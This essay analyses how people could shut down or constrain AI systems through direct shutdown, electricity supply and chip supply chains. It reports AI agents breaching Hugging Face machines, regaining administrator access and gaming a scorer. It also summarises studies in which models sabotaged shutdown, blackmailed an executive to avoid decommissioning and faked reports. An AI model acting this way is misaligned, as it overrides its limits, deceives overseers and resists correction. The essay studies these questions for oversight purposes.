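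OpenAI says it let the run continue in June because the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The on-call staff also seem to have treated stopping as the choice that needed justifying. Dependence on the agents doesn't explain the decision, since stopping the run would have done little more than delay a test result.

OpenAI has since reversed that presumption. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools that would halt a test when nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI was judging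 its own system and already knew what to look for. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

A rule that staff shut an agent down whenever they are unsure about it is practical when a false alarm interrupts a test. If the same rule applied to agents that process payments or schedule operations, every doubt would cause an outage, and managers would soon be under pressure to relax the rule.

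Hugging Face also had no authority to shut the agents down, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. It could cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild its own machines, and it reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI itself now says it needs to decide who may pause or terminate agents and who may approve restarting them.

### Reaching every copy

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR thinks some external process probably killed the agents, but doesn't know what it was. If METR is right, that process ended hundreds of agents at once. It doesn't appear to have been a response, because OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack.

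Hundreds of agents had been easy to stop together, but the deliberate shutdown took longer. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and had reports by 23 July that everything using that family of models was off. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another saved version that was missing from the 23 July reports. That version was still running and getting little use, and OpenAI shut it down too.

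What agents leave behind on a machine can also be used after they are shut down. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material left from the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator access. To keep a system off, its owner therefore has to clean up the machines it used as well as restrict access to the model. OpenAI moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the other copies.

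Nobody could shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can take down the download page, which slows new users, but it can't delete or even list the copies on other people's machines, and their owners may have retrained or renamed them. In July, Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers to analyse the attack, because the commercial models it tried first had refused. Their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Running an open model independently of its developer would also protect an attacker. If the agents had run on one, as Hugging Face thought possible, the authorities would have had to find the machines and get each owner or host to switch them off.

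### When users want the system back

Even a model that runs only on its developer's computers can be hard to retire if people like it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users liked the old model's warmer manner and protested, and within about a day OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a final retirement date, and it withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February despite more protests. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. At first, other companies could still use the model in their own products through OpenAI's API.

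The users had no technical means of keeping GPT-4o running, but they delayed its shutdown by six months by cancelling subscriptions and embarrassing the company. OpenAI withdrew the model once nearly everyone had moved to a newer one, so the case is better evidence that popularity can delay a shutdown than that it can prevent one. But OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4o for commercial reasons and could wait. If it had found signs of hidden aims in a model, six months would have been a long time to leave it running, and users who had seen nothing wrong might have been just as hard to persuade.

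### Whether models accept shutdown

Researchers have also tested whether a model will interfere with its own shutdown. In the best-known experiments, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of questions to answer. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next question would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that over more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even with an explicit instruction to allow it.

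The models may have resisted shutdown because they had conflicting orders, to finish the questions and to let themselves be shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), a reply to Palisade's early results. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's larger study found that clearer instructions often helped but did not work for every model. Oddly, models complied less when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

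*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that most results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the finding that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be a catastrophe. Palisade's experiment supports the finding but provides little evidence for the stronger claim. Resistance also doesn't reveal a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which forces a small model to choose between "keep" and "stop", explicitly gives this caution about its own test.

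The ability to shut a model down gives people leverage only over those who would lose something by it, which today usually means the company that earns money from the model. A model that interferes with shutdown only because it is trying to finish its questions has no stake in its own survival, so threatening to shut it down wouldn't get better terms from it. People would still want the off switch to work, for safety.

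A newer approach tries to make shutdown tests more realistic, since models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes recordings of agents doing programming tasks or working with real developers, and inserts a shutdown request partway through. This lets researchers see how a model responds during ordinary work, without inventing a new task for each test.

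Asking a model to stop is a poor way to stop it. *The Law of Stop* argues that an instruction is just one of the inputs that affect what the model does. The model's output becomes an action only when the program running the model carries it out. Whoever controls that program can end the run without the model's cooperation, as long as the agent can't tamper with the program or the machine it runs on. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator control of some of the machines around them.

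An agent might also pressure or deceive the people who decide whether to shut it down. *The Law of Stop* describes an Anthropic experiment in which leading models, placed in an imaginary company that planned to decommission them, blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In another study, financial agents facing dismissal faked their profit reports. Both situations were staged, and the July incident looked quite different. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to fool the automatic scorer but saw little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the agents METR studied decided to wait for it to come back.

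### Last-resort measures

No single company could turn off a hostile AI that had spread to computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considers what governments could try.

One way to shut down AI systems is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a huge area. Covering the world would take many explosions, and some computers would probably survive. The pulse would also disable water pumps, hospitals and the food supply, and a nuclear state might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

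Governments could instead try to shut down the internet. It has no central switch, so the many organisations that run its networks would have to act together, using communications they were about to lose. Copies of the hostile system on local machines could keep running. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the system or occupy the computing power it needs. Those programs would have to spread widely and act without much supervision, so people could lose control of them as well.

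None of these is a dependable way to shut AI systems down, and the first two would do enormous harm even if they worked. A government might use one if it believed the alternative was human extinction, but it would not use one in a dispute over the price of computing time or the division of profits, and an AI side would know that.

### When the threat is credible

In the earlier example, people raised their share of 100 from 35 to 47.5 by threatening a shutdown in which the AI side would lose 40 and people would lose 15. Those figures assume that the shutdown is certain to work. If people would lose 15 whether or not it worked, the threat would increase their share only if the shutdown had a better than 37.5% chance of working. A shutdown that requires six steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, would work about 53% of the time, which gives people 38. If each step had an 85%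 chance, people would get about 35, the same as without the threat.

A threat to shut a system down is credible only if people can carry it out and either would prefer to do so when the time comes or have committed themselves in advance. Both conditions are met fairly well when a model runs on one company's machines, a substitute is ready, and a named person has standing authority to stop it. They are met poorly for a model with public weights, and hardly at all for one that only a worldwide blackout could stop.

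The threat of shutdown weakens when copies of a system belong to many owners in many countries, because any owner who refuses to shut down their copies leaves the system running. If one operator controls all the copies, having a large number of them doesn't weaken the threat much, as the sudden halt on 12 July suggests.

Speed is a bigger threat to the ability to shut systems down. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. OpenAI now intends to respond within an hour, which would be fast enough for an attack at that pace if the monitors raised the alarm at the start. But if an agent had already copied itself elsewhere by then, it would be a problem for everyone who owned a computer that could run it, not just for one company.

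Relying on the agents makes them harder to stop and also weakens the earlier steps. An investigator who needs a model to read the records may be unable to tell whether that model should be switched off too. It would help to keep a separately developed model for investigations, and to have staff practise a full shutdown and time it. Dealing with a forgotten copy found during practice would take an afternoon.

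## Control of electricity and data centres

People who can't rely on a model to stop when told, or can't log in to the machines it runs on, can still cut off the electricity. A data centre stores very little electricity compared with what it uses, so without backup its computers stop within minutes. Batteries commonly power a site just long enough for diesel generators to start, and the generators usually have fuel for a day or two before the operator needs deliveries. A site drawing 1,000 megawatts (MW) would burn about 6 million litres of diesel a day, or roughly 200 tanker loads, so the biggest sites couldn't run on diesel for long.

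### Who can interrupt the supply

Power passes through several hands between the fuel and the server:

| Point in the chain | Who can interrupt it | Effect on the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Pipeline company or other supplier | Little on a large grid, where other plants make up the loss |
| Power plant | The plant's owner | Little, unless the site depends on that plant |
| Transmission grid | The grid operator, which can order utilities to cut demand | Grid power stops within minutes, and backup takes over |
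| Local connection | The utility, which can open the site's circuit breakers | Same as above |
| Site | The site operator | Everything stops at once, because the operator also controls the backup |
| Permits and connection approvals | Regulators and elected officials | None at a running site, but a new one can't start |

Few of these parties may cut the power at will. A utility generally has to serve a customer that pays its bills and follows the rules, and a site operator has contracts with the companies whose models it runs. Armies have no such obligations, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres have already become targets in conflict zones.

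### Emergency powers over large users

Texas has an unusually specific law on cutting power to data centres, *S.B. No. 6*, signed in June 2025. It deals with "firm load shed", the stage of a grid emergency at which the operator has utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. Utilities must have a procedure for cutting off large customers at that stage, and must install any equipment the procedure requires before the customer connects. The rule covers customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial users and critical gas facilities.

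A separate rule applies to new large sites, generally those above 75 MW, whose backup generators can supply at least half their demand. When the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has used nearly all the emergency services it can buy, it can have these sites start their generators or reduce their demand. A data centre can comply by starting its generators, so its AI systems can keep running. ERCOT must also set up a voluntary scheme that pays sites of at least 75 MW to use less power in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

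The law's emergency powers apply only during an electricity shortage. They don't let ERCOT disconnect a data centre because of what an AI system is doing there, so a state would need other legal authority to use the switches for that purpose. But new sites would already have the equipment and procedure for disconnecting them.

Grid operators elsewhere have similar emergency powers. The European Union's 2017 code on electricity emergencies lets transmission operators disconnect customers manually, and Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code provides for rota cuts, in which areas take turns without power. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, which may make officials more inclined to protect them than to cut them off.

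### The Texas pause

In August 2026, Abbott tried a slower form of leverage by refusing new connections. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that regulators had to audit every data centre seeking to join ERCOT's grid before any could go ahead. ERCOT was considering requests for over 474 gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW), more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of them came from data centres. In a published letter to the regulators, Abbott complained that some data centres had not complied with a state survey of their power and water use.

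The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, stopped letting new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

The pause had large gaps. It applied only to new connections, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested it might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or sites that generated all their own power. Much of the 474 GW was speculative. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier.

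On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. Within days, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups cited in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026). Abbott's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits.

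La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. The state's environmental agency resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit. The first data-centre permit since then appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. But a permit to build does not include a grid connection, and as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause.

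KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the audit had responded by 3 December, though only six had said they were open to publishing their individual answers. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to impose her own moratorium when she took office in January. Officials elsewhere have used the same leverage. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data-centre applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

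The threat of refusal evidently got developers to provide information, since they answered the audit when they needed a connection. Refusing connections would be much less useful in an urgent dispute with AI agents, because existing machines would keep running. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Texas delayed connections to only one grid, but if every new site in the world were delayed by four months, the largest site's power would be about 24% lower on that trend than it would otherwise have been.

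### How concentrated the sites are

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW, according to the IEA. That was up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand, and expects the amount used by AI-focused data centres to triple.

A few data centres now have power capacities comparable to a city's average demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures cover computing hardware but not cooling, and Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.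 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch's list of planned capacity, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

In September, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch raised the estimate to 46% in December, with a range of 30% to 79%. Even at the low end, authorities would need to switch off fewer than a hundred sites to stop a large part of the world's AI computing.

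Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Human Progress reports that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. China and Europe matter more when data centres of all kinds are counted. Together with the United States, they account for about 85% of data centre electricity use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

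A few governments could therefore cut off most of the supply. This makes the leverage easier to use but leaves most people without direct control over it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. A hospital in Kenya might rely on a model running in an Ohio data centre, but Kenya's government can't shut that data centre down or keep it running.

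### Sites that make their own power

In the earlier bargaining example, people could charge the AI side 50 for electricity until it could buy generators for 8. On-site gas plants are the closest real equivalent to those generators. Data centre developers want them partly because the average wait for a grid connection exceeds four years in the main markets, according to JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*.

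Most of these plants don't exist yet. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 report, lists 70 GW of proposed on-site power but only 5.6 GW under construction. It gives lead times of five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers, so a developer that orders a turbine today may wait longer for it than for a grid connection. According to the IEA, a site that relies on its own gas also has to overbuild its generating capacity by 30% to 70% to supply a critical and variable load reliably.

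The IEA thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030. If capacity has to exceed demand by 30%, 27 GW would serve about 21 GW of demand. That is roughly a fifth of the IEA's projected average draw for all data centres, so most would still depend on the grid.

The most capable AI systems may be among the first to stop depending on the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses, which would use several gigawatts, intend to run their own off-grid supply. Kern counts an off-grid power plant that Chevron is developing for Microsoft among the Texas projects that are going ahead.

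A data centre that leaves the grid and runs on gas turbines still depends on people. ERCOT and the local utility can no longer cut its power, but the pipeline company can. Gas is bulky to store, so the turbines would stop soon after the pipeline closed unless the site had another fuel. The pipeline may also supply gas for heating homes, which would make officials reluctant to close it.

Batteries only delay a shutdown until they run out, so a site with four hours of storage can run for four hours after its power is cut. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, largely because the power demand of AI computing can swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second. The gigawatt figure measures how fast the batteries can deliver energy, not how long they can do so.

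Nuclear power would be harder to cut off by withholding fuel, because a reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional deals between data-centre operators and small-reactor projects have grown from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. Those reactors aren't operating yet, and developers generally promise the first for around 2030 or later. A reactor needs a licence, however, which gives governments a legal way to shut it down.

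### Moving the work elsewhere

An operator that loses one site can try to move its work to others. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* reports that the IEA considers this possible but sees "numerous challenges". The receiving site needs a copy of the model and enough spare chips to run it.

Suppose an AI company has ten equal sites, each running at 90% of capacity. If one loses power, the other nine have just enough spare capacity to take over its work. If three lose power, the remaining seven can take on only about a quarter of their work. A government with one site on its territory could therefore cause little more than a brief interruption, while three such governments acting together could cut the company's output by 22%.

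The largest computing jobs are harder to move abroad. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. So an operator that lost one of the biggest American sites would probably first have to find capacity at other American sites, which are subject to the same federal government.

### Sites with few staff

Oracle representatives have said the Abilene project will create 1,000 long-term jobs. Kern compares this with a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 people needed to run the campus. With so few staff, fewer people are on site to notice a problem or open a circuit breaker by hand, though sites still need maintenance crews.

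Software already controls much of the switching and cooling in data centres. An agent that took over a site's control system might start the generators, or keep breakers closed when staff wanted to open them. The utility could still cut the line outside the site, but utilities also switch power remotely, and the IEA warns that a more digital energy sector has new vulnerabilities to cyberattack. A manual switch with no network connection, and someone nearby with authority to use it, would be cheap protection.

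### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would run on solar panels, so it would have no grid connection to cut. Only small demonstrations have flown. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and Google announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Nobody has built anything in orbit close to the size of Abilene, so build times can't be estimated from past projects. Supplying 1,000 MW would take about three square kilometres of solar panels, at 25% efficiency and in constant sunlight.

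If data centres were on satellites, people would still control the rockets, replacement parts and radio links, but the company operating the satellites would hold most of the power to stop them. If it refused, or lost control of them, a government could jam their signals or deny the company further launches, but neither would necessarily stop the computing on board. For a data centre on the ground, the government could send an engineer to a substation to cut off the electricity.

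### What a power cut costs people

Cutting electricity to a whole region would usually hurt people before it stopped the AI systems. Homes would lose power at once, while a data centre would start its generators. Hospitals have generators too, but many clinics, shops and water pumps don't. Officials therefore have much more credible leverage over a site if they can disconnect it separately, and the Texas law requires that this be possible for new large customers.

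In the earlier example, people had a fallback of 20, the AI side had 50, and people got 35 of the 100 available. Suppose shutting down a group of data centres would lower the AI side's fallback by 10. If officials can disconnect those sites separately, and this lowers people's own fallback by only 2, people's share rises to 39. If officials have to black out a whole region, and this lowers people's fallback by 20, their share falls to 30, which is less than the 35 they would get by making no threat.

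Switching off one data centre cuts power to every customer inside it, even if other sites stay on. Epoch notes that a data centre can run many workloads at once, so the building that runs an AI agent may also process a bank's payments or store a clinic's records. A campus used only for training models is the easiest to switch off, because a week without power there mostly delays a future model. Agents already working in the economy are more likely to share buildings with services people need that day, and officials may not have time to move those services elsewhere once a dispute has started.

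## Control of chip fabrication

Cutting off a data centre's electricity can stop its computers within days, because the centre uses power as it arrives. Chips last for years, so if people refused to sell the AI side any more of them, its existing machines would keep running. The embargo would hurt the AI side more slowly, as installed chips failed without replacements and it missed out on growth.

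If 10% of chips fail each year, 73% still run after three years. If the AI side's computing capacity would have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a one-year embargo on new chips leaves it with 40% of what it would have had. Better estimates of both rates now exist, though people disagree a lot about the failure rate.

### How long installed chips last

Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. According to TrendForce, failures of the chips and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, which would be equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. At that rate, 75% would still work after three years.

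But a fault can interrupt a job without killing a chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Corrupted calculations interrupted it 37 times, and the engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and faults in the chips' processors and memory caused about 31% of them. Even if every one of those faults had killed a chip, about 3% of the chips would have died per year, assuming eight chips per server.

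Long-run data on chip failure come mainly from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan for the figure that chips lasted about 2.8 years before failing, and assumes a loss of 30% a year. Using the same study, Goedecke finds in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years. Cooling explains some of the gap. If 2.8 years is the average age of the chips that failed, it also excludes the chips that never failed, and 30% is much too high.

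Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces a similar claim to what was probably a paid interview, in which the architect had a reason to sound sure. Goedecke also notes that Google says it has run eight-year-old chips at full load. It seems safer to assume that most chips would outlast a three-year embargo.

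Companies often replace chips that still work. According to figures cited in Fortune (2026), an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost over $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more computing with the same electricity. If nobody could buy newer chips, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones.

An embargo would hurt more if it covered repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) mentions that IBM had hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to repair. At those rates, between 54% and 78% of the hardware would still be working after a year without repairs. Operators could probably keep more of it running by taking parts from broken machines.

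Chip failures are a bigger problem for training a model than for running agents. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed chip stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Their new method restarts only the affected group of chips and raises the figure to 80%. An agent needs far fewer chips, and if they fail, the operator can restart it on others.

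### What an embargo costs in lost growth

Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it would have kept tripling, a complete embargo would have these effects:

| Length of embargo | Chips still running if 2% fail a year | If 9% fail | If 30% fail | Capacity compared with no embargo, if 9% fail |
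|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 91% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 years | 96% | 83% | 49% | 9% |
| 3 years | 94% | 75% | 34% | 3% |

Nearly all of the loss in the last column is lost growth. Even if no chip ever failed, the AI side would have only 4% of the capacity it could have expected after three years. But it would lose only about 9% in the first month and 2% in the first week.

Chips that had been sold but were not yet running would delay the effect further. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI's main estimate is that only the equivalent of 16 million was running. If an embargo had begun then, running capacity could still have grown by a quarter as the remaining chips were installed.

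During an embargo on new chips, a single AI company could keep growing for longer by taking capacity from others. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10–15%. Anthropic has since agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, from its rival xAI. An embargo wouldn't have prevented that deal. Better software would also let the same chips run more agents.

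How much the lost growth matters depends on the AI side's goals. A model whose only goal is to keep running loses almost nothing for years. The embargo would badly hurt a company trying to stay ahead of its competitors if it applied only to that company, but much less if it applied to everyone. The embargo is therefore a weak threat in a dispute that people need to settle this month, and a stronger one against an AI side that is counting on being much more powerful in two years. It could also slow the kind of rapid shift in power that, in Powell's model, makes fighting early worthwhile.

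### Where the supply chain is narrow

Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps that very few companies can do. Nvidia-designed chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, but none of these companies manufactures its own chips. The shares below are rough industry figures from around 2025.

| Step | Companies able to do it | Leader's share |
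|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Leading-edge fabs, the factories that make the processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC, about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | SK Hynix, over half |
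| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC and a few others | TSMC, a large majority |

Because every step is essential, one company or its government can hold up the whole chain. But the steps differ in how soon a refusal to supply would reduce output. Memory goes into every chip, so chipmakers would have to stop once they had used up their stocks. Lithography machines last a long time, so if ASML stopped selling them, existing fabs could keep making chips for as long as they could maintain their machines, and only new fabs would be affected at first.

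Lithography is where a rival supplier takes longest to build. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. A company that already knows how to run a fab can build a new one faster. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Memory and packaging have more suppliers, so the AI side could more easily get better terms by making them compete.

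### Whether fabs could run without their staff

Knowing how to run a fab is also a source of leverage, and fab workers hold much of that knowledge. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how long this leverage will last.

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is tacit, learned on the job and never written down. For example, a machine may need particular settings, and only the person who looks after it knows what goes wrong without them.

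Cotra gives two reasons why this might not stop AI systems. Companies could train AI on the work of fab staff, because automating it would be profitable. Future systems might also learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. A fab that replaced its staff would save their wages, but it might not make chips any faster. He supposes that machines already do most of the routine tasks, leaving people with jobs like repairing a machine in the middle of the night. Cotra replies that the profit would come mainly from building more fabs, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge may be what limits expansion.

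If Lee is right about that, companies have a stronger reason to capture the knowledge, and they would especially want to record the work of an engineer whose skill a $20 billion factory depends on. Lee accepts that people will try. His argument is a better reason to expect slow progress than to expect none.

TSMC's experience in Arizona supports part of each view. In 2023 it postponed production by a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. By late 2024 the new fab was reportedly producing usable chips at about the same rate as those in Taiwan. The need to pass on tacit knowledge delayed the project, but the Arizona workers learned it within a few years. They had experienced colleagues to teach them, though, and nobody would in Lee's example.

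Modern fabs move silicon wafers between machines on overhead tracks, and software routes them. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people, though that includes researchers and office staff as well as fab workers. Cotra would like someone to study how physically automated TSMC is and what people still do at each step of the production chain. Repeating the study each year would show how fast the staff's leverage was shrinking.

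A strike by fab staff would take effect much sooner than a chip embargo would, but it would only reduce the fab's output. The AI side's installed machines would keep running, so a strike would affect it as slowly as any other interruption in supply.

### American export controls on China

The best test of chips as leverage is the United States' attempt, begun in 2022, to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market that complied with the rules. The first of these, the A800 and H800, exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the A100 and H100 they replaced, but Epoch AI's sales data list them as equal in computing power. After the United States tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia sold the H20, which Epoch AI rates at about 15% of the H100's computing power.

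China also built up its own supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Huawei's quarterly AI chip output roughly tripled between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, though it warns that its Huawei figures are rough. Huawei's output that quarter was still only about a tenth of Nvidia's sales of a single model, the B300.

Chinese companies could also use chips they weren't allowed to import. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) describes a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, whose advanced chips Chinese firms used remotely. An AI agent with money could rent computing power in the same way, perhaps through a company whose owners didn't know who the customer was.

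In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed in January. China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips. The government also took a 25% tariff, a rare case of a state using its control of chips to raise revenue.

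By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. But deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Beijing was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

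Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 16 November the US government had moved to stop foreign data centres from buying advanced American chips if they planned to give Chinese companies remote access. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but didn't name any. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were necessary, though some members of Congress want them.

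Withholding the chips seems to have cost Nvidia little. The bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. A threat to cut off every AI company would be much less credible than a threat to cut off one buyer while others are waiting, because it would leave the chipmakers with hardly any customers.

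China refused chips that the US had approved for sale, which suggests that using this leverage too often is risky. A buyer who expects to be cut off again may accept worse chips now to avoid depending on the seller later. AI agents would find this harder than China did because they have no fabs or engineers of their own, but they could pay someone who has them.

### Controls built into the chips

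People could make this leverage take effect much faster by designing chips that need permission to keep working. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would be a smaller step in that direction, requiring exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. The check can't show what the chip is doing or who is using it. A slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is, and a chip disconnected from the internet won't reply.

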